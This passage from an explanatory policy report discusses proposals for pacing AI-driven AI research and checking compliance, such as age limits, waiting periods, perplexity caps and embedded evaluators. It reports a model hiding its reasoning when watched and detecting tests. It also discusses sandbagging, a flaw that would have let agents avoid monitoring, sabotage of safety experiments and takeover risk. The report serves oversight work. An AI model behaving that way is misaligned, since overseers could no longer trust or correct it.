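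The age limit's effect grows as progress speeds up. If AI is improving slowly, a nine-month-old model is almost as good as a new one, so the rule barely slows research. In Chan and colleagues' example, the software becomes about four times as efficient in the first eight months of the takeoff and more than a hundred times as efficient in the remaining nine. A company near the end of such a takeoff would have to do its research with models far behind its best. The AI Futures Project likewise projects that, compared with minimum shares of compute, the age limit would allow faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones.

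This could make the rule easier to accept politically. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly have less reason to object, because the rule would hardly matter if they are right. The age limit would also reverse the usual order, in which developers use new models internally before they sell them. A company that wanted any return from a new model in the first nine months would have to release it, and the public would see what the model could do before the company used it for AI research.

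The AI Futures Project sees another benefit in keeping the newest models out of AI research. A sufficiently capable model with its own aims might sabotage safety experiments or train its successor to share those aims. The age limit would delay the use of such models in AI research and give researchers nine months to study each new model before relying on it.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's proposal argued that capabilities would build up during the delay without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Releasing the models to customers would provide some of that feedback, but a model can behave well in customer service and still tamper with an experiment on its own successor. Researchers could look for such behaviour in controlled tests, if the rule allowed such tests.

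The same reader pointed out that it is hard to say when training ends, because developers keep improving a model for months after its main training run. If every later adjustment restarted the nine-month wait, a company could not repair a security flaw in a research model without losing the use of it. If later adjustments did not count, the company could keep training an old model until it was as capable as a new one. A workable rule would probably have to permit repairs and test whether the adjusted model had become better at AI research.

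A rule that AI research may only use models at least nine months old also does little to limit efficiency gains. Researchers could find ways to run the same model on a tenth of the compute, which would give the company ten times as many automated researchers. Delaying only capability could still prevent a lasting acceleration, which needs quick progress in both capability and efficiency. Between new models, however, research would speed up more than one would expect from the nine-month limit.

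The AI Futures Project mentions two variants. The government could ban all AI assistance in AI research, which would remove the feedback loop but also the help companies already rely on. Or it could cap the capability of models used for research, measured by a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A cap would not depend on when training ended. But the group thinks a single country could keep the cap fixed only if it were fairly high, and if it rose over time, someone would have to decide when to raise it.

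### A waiting period after each new model

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the slowness of human researchers used to be a safeguard, because they needed months to produce each new model and everyone had time to study the last one and prepare for the next. Hammond wants the leading companies to create artificial buffers between large steps in capability once AI does the research. He extrapolated linearly from the shrinking gaps between releases and got roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027, though he questioned whether daily releases would make sense. The industry was nowhere near that rate by the end of November 2026, so the extrapolation fails as a forecast, but the argument for buffers does not depend on it.

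Amodei moved towards a similar idea over the autumn of 2026. In September he called for limits on the rate of progress without specifying them, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The principles for legislation in his November essay include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". According to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, the proposal would require a developer that trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. The developer could use the model for safety work in the meantime, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The law would apply only to frontier companies.

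Anthropic has voluntarily begun a shorter version. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that for the first 14 days after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to help develop later models. Anthropic announced the rule along with a delay to its next training run. Diario TI reports that the new model may do safety and alignment research during the 14 days, and that Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He admits that 14 days is much shorter than the period he proposes for the law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

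Suppose a company finishes a model, goes through such a wait, and only then begins any work on the next one. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, would make a six-month cycle about 40% longer and a one-month cycle 3.5 times as long. The table applies the same calculation to Anthropic's trial and to a nine-month wait.

| Length of wait | Six-month cycle becomes | One-month cycle becomes |
|---|---|---|
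| 14 days | 1.1 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| 75 days | 1.4 times as long | 3.5 times as long |
| Nine months | 2.5 times as long | 10 times as long |

In this illustration, a wait also sets a maximum speed. A company that had to wait 75 days each time would produce fewer than five generations of models a year, however quickly AI could do the research. With a 14-day wait, it could still produce about 26.

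These figures are upper bounds, because work would continue during the wait. The company's older models would keep doing research, and its staff could prepare data and plan experiments for the new model to start on as soon as the wait ended. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without help from AI. If Anthropic lost all that help for 75 days, it would fall only about 37 days behind, which would lengthen a six-month cycle by about 20%. The actual delay would be shorter, because the company would lose only its newest model. Diario TI reports that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for METR's finding from publication for commercial reasons, so the finding is hard to check.

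For now, the 14-day rule probably slows Anthropic very little. It could matter more as AI does more of the research, because the old models would then fall further behind the new ones and people could make up less of the difference. Amodei claims only that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting immediately on its successor. The trial can also show whether a company can apply the rule at all, since it must decide which models advance the frontier and which projects count as capability research.

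### Where a waiting period could leak

If a law covered only a "much more capable" model, a company could avoid the waiting period by releasing a long series of small upgrades, like the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, and still end up with a far more capable model in its research teams. The law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period, so that small gains added up. Anthropic's trial leaves less room for this tactic because it covers every model that advances the frontier, though someone must still decide which models do.

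The law could leave another gap if it made only frontier companies wait. A smaller firm could buy access to the new model, use it for AI research during those 60 to 90 days, and sell or publish its findings, which the frontier company could then use. Lawmakers could forbid frontier companies to buy such research but could hardly stop them from reading published work.

In a thread that Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog in June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that if the company with the best model says AI progress should slow down, it should prevent its own organisation from using that model for frontier research. Others could use it freely. Howard wants to keep one company from getting far ahead of the others, not to slow recursive self-improvement. His proposal would probably do more to keep competitors close than to slow the field, since they could all use the strongest model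 available to catch up.

The exemption for safety work brings back a harder version of the problem of telling safety research from capability research. During the wait, the company could use its newest model entirely for projects it described as safety research, and some of the results would help train the next model. A strict regulator might remove the exemption, but then the newest model, the best researcher available, could not be used for safety work during a period intended to make AI safer.

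The AI Futures Project has a possible answer, though it was designed for the age limit. Companies would have to set aside a minimum share of compute for published safety research, and could not use AI for safety research on the rest of their compute. If the new model could work only within the set-aside share, nobody would have to judge the purpose of each project, because competitors would see all the results. The company would still learn from them but gain no private head start. The group thinks this kind of exemption is worth having only if it does not make the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Otherwise, the group would allow no exceptions, even for testing and monitoring.

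## Rules that limit how capable or how risky a system may be

A cap on research compute treats all research alike. A developer that finds a safer way to train its models gets no extra compute, and one that discovers a dangerous ability while under the cap may continue. Other proposals from 2026 would instead regulate what the research produces, by barring developers from training or using a system that is too capable for its safeguards, or from creating more than a set amount of risk.

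Developers tried this idea voluntarily before anyone proposed it as law. They published "if-then commitments", in which they promised to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a given ability, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these commitments to an early version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. He favoured this approach because risk management as mature as nuclear power's could easily take decades to develop.

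### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI proposed two principles for standards that all frontier developers would share. The first would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. OpenAI's reason is that even if AI is perfectly aligned, people may be unable to control a system vastly beyond their understanding. The limit would rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety techniques grew. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

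OpenAI wants the test for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well overseers can tell what a model is doing and why. Overseers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the model Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading. Astra could also tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

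The limit relative to human ability is harder to turn into a rule because there is no agreed way to measure how much smarter than people a system is. Exams don't help once AI gets every answer right, since a system slightly better than the experts and one vastly better could both get perfect scores. A regulator would also have to choose whom to compare the system with, such as one expert, a company's whole research staff, or experts working with AI. If the comparison is with people using AI, each new model could make those people more capable and so help justify raising the limit for the next model.

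OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit (2026) reproduced. He expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress for now, and thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to become. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, which Casar describes as AI "too powerful for humans to control". An outright ban also needs a measurable definition, because courts would have to decide which systems fit that description.

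### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure, describing it as its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for it eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen, and lower scores are better. If a text has three tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25%, the product of those probabilities is 10%. A model that gave each correct token a probability of about 46% would have the same product. Perplexity is 1 divided by that typical probability, or about 2.15, so the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which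 is 0.77 here.

The table converts the scores that Pachocki gives for OpenAI's models back into typical probabilities.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
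| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until their ability to monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. He thinks AI could produce many rapid improvements in training as soon as 2027, and that monitoring would probably not improve fast enough to keep up.

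A limit on perplexity is appealing partly because it does not require knowing which dangers to test for. It would hold back the whole model, including dangerous skills that nobody has thought of and that a test of hacking ability would miss. But this generality also makes the limit hard to set. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, so a dangerous one might appear well before the limit or long after it.

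Comparing models from different developers is even harder, because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose a second developer splits the same short text into two tokens instead of three, and its model also gives the whole text a probability of 10%. That model's log-perplexity is then 1.15 instead of 0.77, although both models predicted the text equally well. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring uncertainty per byte of text, which would remove this difference.

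The choice of test data would still be a problem. OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code, so a model trained mostly on code would have an advantage over one trained mostly on novels. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Microsoft published a directly comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models. Microsoft could do this because it had access to OpenAI's test data, which most competitors lack, and cuts text into tokens in the same way. If OpenAI published the data, developers could train on it and improve their scores without making their models more capable. Pachocki believes that companies committed to transparency can find measures that work across laboratories.

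A larger weakness is that perplexity only measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Later training and more time to reason can both make a model far more useful without improving its score. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. If governments had frozen perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of the progress it made up to late 2025. Pachocki lists this weakness himself, and OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to detect whatever a model gained after pretraining.

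The scale may also be uneven. No model can reach zero, because some text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects that as models approach that limit, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Regulators would then need to space their thresholds more closely without knowing by how much.

Perplexity still has an advantage over compute, because it improves when a developer finds a better algorithm, even without extra chips. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls it a natural metric to track and to build limits around. Perplexity seems well suited to showing whether one developer's pretraining is speeding up. To serve as a legal limit for several developers, it would first need common test data and a way to account for training done after pretraining. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity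 Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he did not specify who would verify that developers had reached the milestone.

### Blocking models that lack matching safeguards

Amodei wants a government agency to set the thresholds. In June 2026 he published *Policy on the AI Exponential* along with a legislative proposal that treated AI models somewhat like aircraft. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), outside experts would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block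 the release of a model that failed.

His November proposal also covers training and internal use, which matters because a takeoff could happen largely inside the companies. A developer would have to assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model and again when it started using the model internally. The assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security. The developer would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would then test the model and check how well the developer protects it from theft. If the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could stop its training, internal use or release through a defined administrative process.

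Under Dario Amodei's proposal, an agency could also block models without evidence of immediate danger, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed commentary. The agency would set capability thresholds, with safety and security requirements for each, and block any model that crossed a threshold without meeting them. Amodei prefers this to capping compute.

The two powers differ in who bears the burden of proof. Astra's testers could not say whether it was safe. An agency that had to show an unacceptable risk would have struggled to block Astra on that basis, but one that required proof of safeguards could have refused permission. The power to require proof of safeguards is much stronger when a model is hard to monitor.

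Unlike a compute cap, blocking also gives developers a reason to improve their safeguards, since a company that meets the requirements can continue. But the rule slows progress only when the requirements are hard to meet. Anthropic's recent delay gives a rough idea of the effect. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if the improvements fall short. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the delay.

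Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory assessments and tests but doubts that they would have much effect. The major developers already test their models before release, so a new requirement adds little unless someone can act on a bad result. He also doubts that a law could define a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law and keeps a separate policy that it actually follows.

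A rule about capability also needs a simple way to decide which developers it covers, and training compute is one. A critic quoted by Hot Air complains that sample legislation circulated by Anthropic sets the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, about 1% of what the current leaders use. California and New York set theirs at 10^26. If the complaint is accurate, the bill would extend well beyond the leading companies, although Amodei says he wants rules that apply entirely or mostly to them. One argument for a low threshold is that if better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year, developers could match today's leading models with a hundredth of the compute in a little over four years.

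### A maximum level of risk

The last of the AI Futures Project's four options would regulate risk directly. The government would choose several outside risk assessors and give each the same access as a company employee. They would estimate the probability that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking power from people. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to keep its average below a limit, such as 1% a month.

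Assessors have to anticipate failures because an irreversible one leaves no chance to learn from it. They would rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company wanted to let a new model run experiments unattended. It might argue that the model could not copy itself out of the data centre without setting off an alarm, and cite tests in which experts tried to make it do so. The company might also need plans for what to do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected, and reasons to believe that its managers would follow those plans.

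This rule would reward anything that reduces risk. Companies could agree to use safer algorithms that need ten times as much compute, because that would lower each company's estimated risk. A company that caught a model trying to pass on its own aims to its successor would have a reason to withdraw the model, whereas a compute cap would only slow the company down. Companies could also move faster when their safety case was strong, so more of the extra time could come late in the takeoff, as the AI Futures Project wants.

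In its example of an 18-month takeoff, the group assumes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed. It estimates that the rule could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It equates the 40% figure to a risk of roughly 1% per company per month, with three frontier companies.

The arithmetic is right. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. With a 99% chance of getting through each one safely, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99^54, or about 58%, which leaves a 42% chance of disaster. By the same method, the 75% figure corresponds to a risk of about 2.5% per company per month, so the rule would have to cut that risk by more than half, to 1%.

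This calculation treats the three companies' risks as independent. If they all used the same methods, so that a hidden flaw would cause a disaster at all three in the same month or at none, the total would be about 17%. The calculation also assumes that the takeoff still takes 18 months. If the rule lengthened the takeoff to 30 months and each company stayed at the 1% limit, the chance of disaster would rise to about 60%. Keeping the total at 42% over that period would require a limit of about 0.6% a month. A regulator would therefore need to limit the total risk over the whole takeoff as well as the monthly risk. The AI Futures Project expects monthly limits to vary, since the early stages may be less dangerous than the later ones.

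The group compares its limit with the US Federal Aviation Administration's, which it says allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit. If the three companies met the aviation standard for 18 months, the total chance of disaster would be about one in 25,000.

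The AI Futures Project calls its threshold "enormously high" and notes that the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. It based the number on what the United States could achieve alone if China did not regulate adequately, and would tighten the limit if China did. It thinks even 1% might be extremely difficult to reach in a fast-changing situation. The figure therefore reflects the least bad outcome the group considers available, and is a poor guide to how much risk would be acceptable if countries could agree on more.

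It would be hard to check whether the assessors were right. If a company's true risk of disaster were 1% a month, it would have an 89% chance of getting through a year without one, and at 3% a month the chance would still be 69%. A year without disaster would therefore do little to show which estimate was correct. The group notes that METR's existing assessments of AI companies contain no numerical risk estimates.

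Assessors would also need to agree on what they are estimating. AI might take power in many small steps, and the AI Futures Project finds it hard to say which step should count as irreversible. A billion deaths would be unmistakable, but governments might have lost the ability to respond long before then. An earlier sign would be that a chief executive cannot switch off the company's own data centre, but this is vaguer and people might find it harder to agree on.

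### What tests and assessors can miss

Both capability limits and risk limits depend on knowing what a model can do. A single score can hide an extreme ability in one field, such as Astra's in cybersecurity. Separate thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and other fields would be better at detecting such an ability. They would still miss one in an unlisted field, which is why Pachocki also wants a general measure.

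Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Only months after ARC-AGI-3 was released, Astra came close to a perfect score on it when it could keep its hidden reasoning, so under those conditions the test can't measure how much better the next model is. A legal threshold tied to such a test would soon stop helping the regulator tell models apart. The AI Futures Project suggests a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some tests kept private so that developers can't train for them. A combined index stays useful longer than a single test, but someone has to keep adding harder tests.

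A model may also score lower than it could, either because its developer trained it to underperform to stay below a threshold or because the model recognised the test and held back by itself. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators could probably detect this behaviour, which researchers call sandbagging. They could give the model extra training on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and have AI auditors search the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to fail. If the model had learned to underperform without anyone intending it, the auditors would find no such signs, and regulators would depend on the extra training and on reading the model's reasoning while that remains possible.

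Even with good tests, people have to judge what the results mean. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their systems safe, and thinks it is hard to build an institution that resists such pressure. An administration could also use a harsh risk estimate to punish a company it disliked, and the company could not prove that the estimate was biased. A compute limit that applies equally to every company leaves less room for this kind of abuse. Amodei's defined administrative process is meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable in the current state of risk assessment. He still supports letting the government block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own.

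A monthly estimate would leave out some dangers. A company could keep its own risk low while a rival stole its model or trained a new one on the model's answers. The company would also have little reason to pay for safety research that might take years to produce results.

Karnofsky's argument for early, imperfect rules is a partial answer, since regulators could begin with crude assessments and revise them often. That works best while mistakes are recoverable, which is a reason to begin before the takeoff. But Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks humans can keep control only with a cap on the rate of progress and does not know a good way to set or implement one.

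The AI Futures Project has become more cautious about its own proposal, the maximum-risk rule. In August it called the rule its best guess at the ideal system, but warned that it needed more preparation than the others and that a poor version could displace approaches that are harder to game. On 1 December Lifland cited a more recent post by the group, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, and argued instead for capping the compute that companies use for AI research.

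## Checking that developers keep the rules

A cap on research compute requires less judgement than a risk estimate, but someone still has to check that companies obey it. An inspector would need to know who holds the chips and what they are used for. To enforce an age limit or a waiting period, the inspector must also know which models exist inside a company, when each one finished training, and whether it has since done research towards its successor. Chips are the easiest of these to check, because a large data centre is hard to hide. Unreleased models and research projects are harder to find, because a model is just a file and a project may involve only a few people and the AI agents they direct.

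### Company reports and whistleblowers

The least intrusive method is to have companies describe their own work. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and METR has reviewed several of them. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about its model's use, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing. Reviewers can catch weak reasoning in a report, but they need inside access to tell what the company left out. For its next review, METR had a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed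 the company's early-warning threshold.

Whistleblowers can supply some of the missing information, such as that managers recorded a training run as customer service. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the government imposed harsh penalties. That depends on staff feeling safe to talk. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately with outside safety researchers. Mowshowitz warns in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the firings could discourage others, whether or not OpenAI was justified. Interviews and whistleblowing will also become less reliable once AI does most of the research, because fewer people will know about any one project.

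### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside inspector with employee-level access to a developer's systems. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss weaknesses in a company's procedures, such as monitoring that does not cover every model.

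In a trial in July and August, two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but only under escort and on devices that never left the building. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected safeguards in use, but the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which only a broad summary is public.

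METR's autumn study of Anthropic went further, drawing on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR's report identified three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Outsiders could hardly have learned this any other way. But METR identified the models by codenames that Anthropic provided, so there may be others it didn't list.

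The same study shows how much uncertainty remains even with good access. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a law imposed stricter rules once the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic and the regulator could cite this result for opposite conclusions, because the interval includes values below and above 2.

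METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have less evidence than METR did. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep evidence from the public, but not from a government inspector bound to secrecy.

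### What became of the September promises

In September Altman matched Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic began giving METR this access in October, in a programme separate from METR's study of Anthropic's research speed. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

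METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

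OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors and much tighter terms. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the reports by CNA and Mowshowitz.

| Evaluator and company | Task | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic may redact limited kinds of information |
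| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months studying whether models try to undermine safeguards | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests | OpenAI approves the assessors and any further access; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
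| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest run of training by trial and reward | Covers one training run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse training runs and the inner workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can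 ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The assessors won some protections. Transluce will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions. These rights let readers see where the evidence is limited, but don't give them the missing evidence.

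Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a regulator, this is the most serious gap, because enforcing a waiting period or a compute share would require that kind of check, and the pilot will give regulators little practice at it.

Trade secrets explain part of the shortfall. CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* addresses this worry with rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Mowshowitz thinks both companies found full access more expensive and annoying than they had expected, even if they had no misconduct to hide.

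Money can also compromise an inspector. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. METR and Transluce accept no payment for their assessments, although the developers give them computing resources.

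Evaluators work inside AI companies by agreement. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the way regulators station permanent inspectors in large banks, but a bank cannot choose its inspectors or send them away. The White House accord that the leading developers signed in September commits them to outside assessments, but it is also voluntary. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. A law could fix this by giving every inspector the same powers at every company.

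### Evidence from the machines

To verify a compute share, an inspector would start with the company's records of which jobs ran on which chips. Suppose the records show 70% of the chips serving customers. The inspector could compare this with customers' bills. If the bills account for only half of the answers those chips could have produced, the company would have to explain the rest. The comparison works only if the inspector knows how much compute an answer takes, which changes whenever engineers make the model more efficient. The records also leave out any machines the company has not declared. The AI Futures Project notes that many companies have begun to share such information with METR, but they do so voluntarily, and no law yet sets a compute share.

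The group also recommends developing software that produces its own evidence, because a company could falsify its records. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can issue a signed statement of which program it is running. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method of proving a claim about a calculation without revealing the calculation. A company might use these tools to prove that a group of machines had run only its January model, without handing over the model. The AI Futures Project thinks companies would find this evidence hard to fake unless they physically tampered with their own data centres, which it considers unlikely. But the evidence would not show what the model was working on. Software attestation is still only a proposal for this kind of enforcement.

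Inspectors could also attach devices to a data centre's network to observe the traffic between machines. Chips training one large model exchange data constantly, whereas chips serving customers can work in smaller groups, so the traffic pattern is a clue to what the chips are doing. The clue is weaker for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks much like serving customers. It would be weaker still for automated researchers, since they are themselves models in use.

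A crude version of network monitoring could expose customers' data, though the AI Futures Project thinks technical measures might prevent this. The group believes embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough within one country. It wants hardware checks mainly for agreements between states, because states have more means to cheat. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to distinguish training from inference. They would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips until these mechanisms exist.

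These methods cover only the machines the inspector knows about. A chip register, which is also still a proposal, would record who holds specialised AI chips and where. Scher and colleagues think new chips would be fairly easy to track, because so few companies make them. To find the chips already sold, they would combine mandatory reporting with supply-chain records, data on electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Their plan would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. This is the most intrusive method, because it would apply to universities and small firms that have never trained a frontier model.

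### Why fixed compute limits lose force

Even a perfect register would become less useful over time, because better algorithms produce the same ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues propose to ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and to require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The table shows how three years of progress would affect those limits if algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite, or roughly sixfold a year, the rate implied by Chan and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months.

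| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over three years | Compute then needed to match a 10^24 run today | Run today that a 10^24 run would then match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

At the faster rate, a developer could match a model from the top of today's permitted range with a run too small to need approval. A developer that stayed just under the ban could match a run of 2.2 × 10^26, about a fifth of what the current leaders use.

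Automated research could weaken the limits much sooner. In Chan and colleagues' example of a software takeoff, efficiency doubles nine times in about 17 months, a 512-fold gain. Rules that set percentages would also become less effective, because developers could achieve more each year with the 5% of compute left for capability research.

The table probably overstates the problem for small runs, since many past improvements helped mainly at large scale. Efficiency would also improve more slowly if the rules slowed research. Regulators could lower the thresholds as algorithms improved, and Scher and colleagues allow for this, but each reduction would bring more ordinary research under supervision. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, relying partly on interviews and whistleblowers for enforcement, but checking what researchers are thinking about is much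 harder than counting chips.

### Whether small hidden projects could matter

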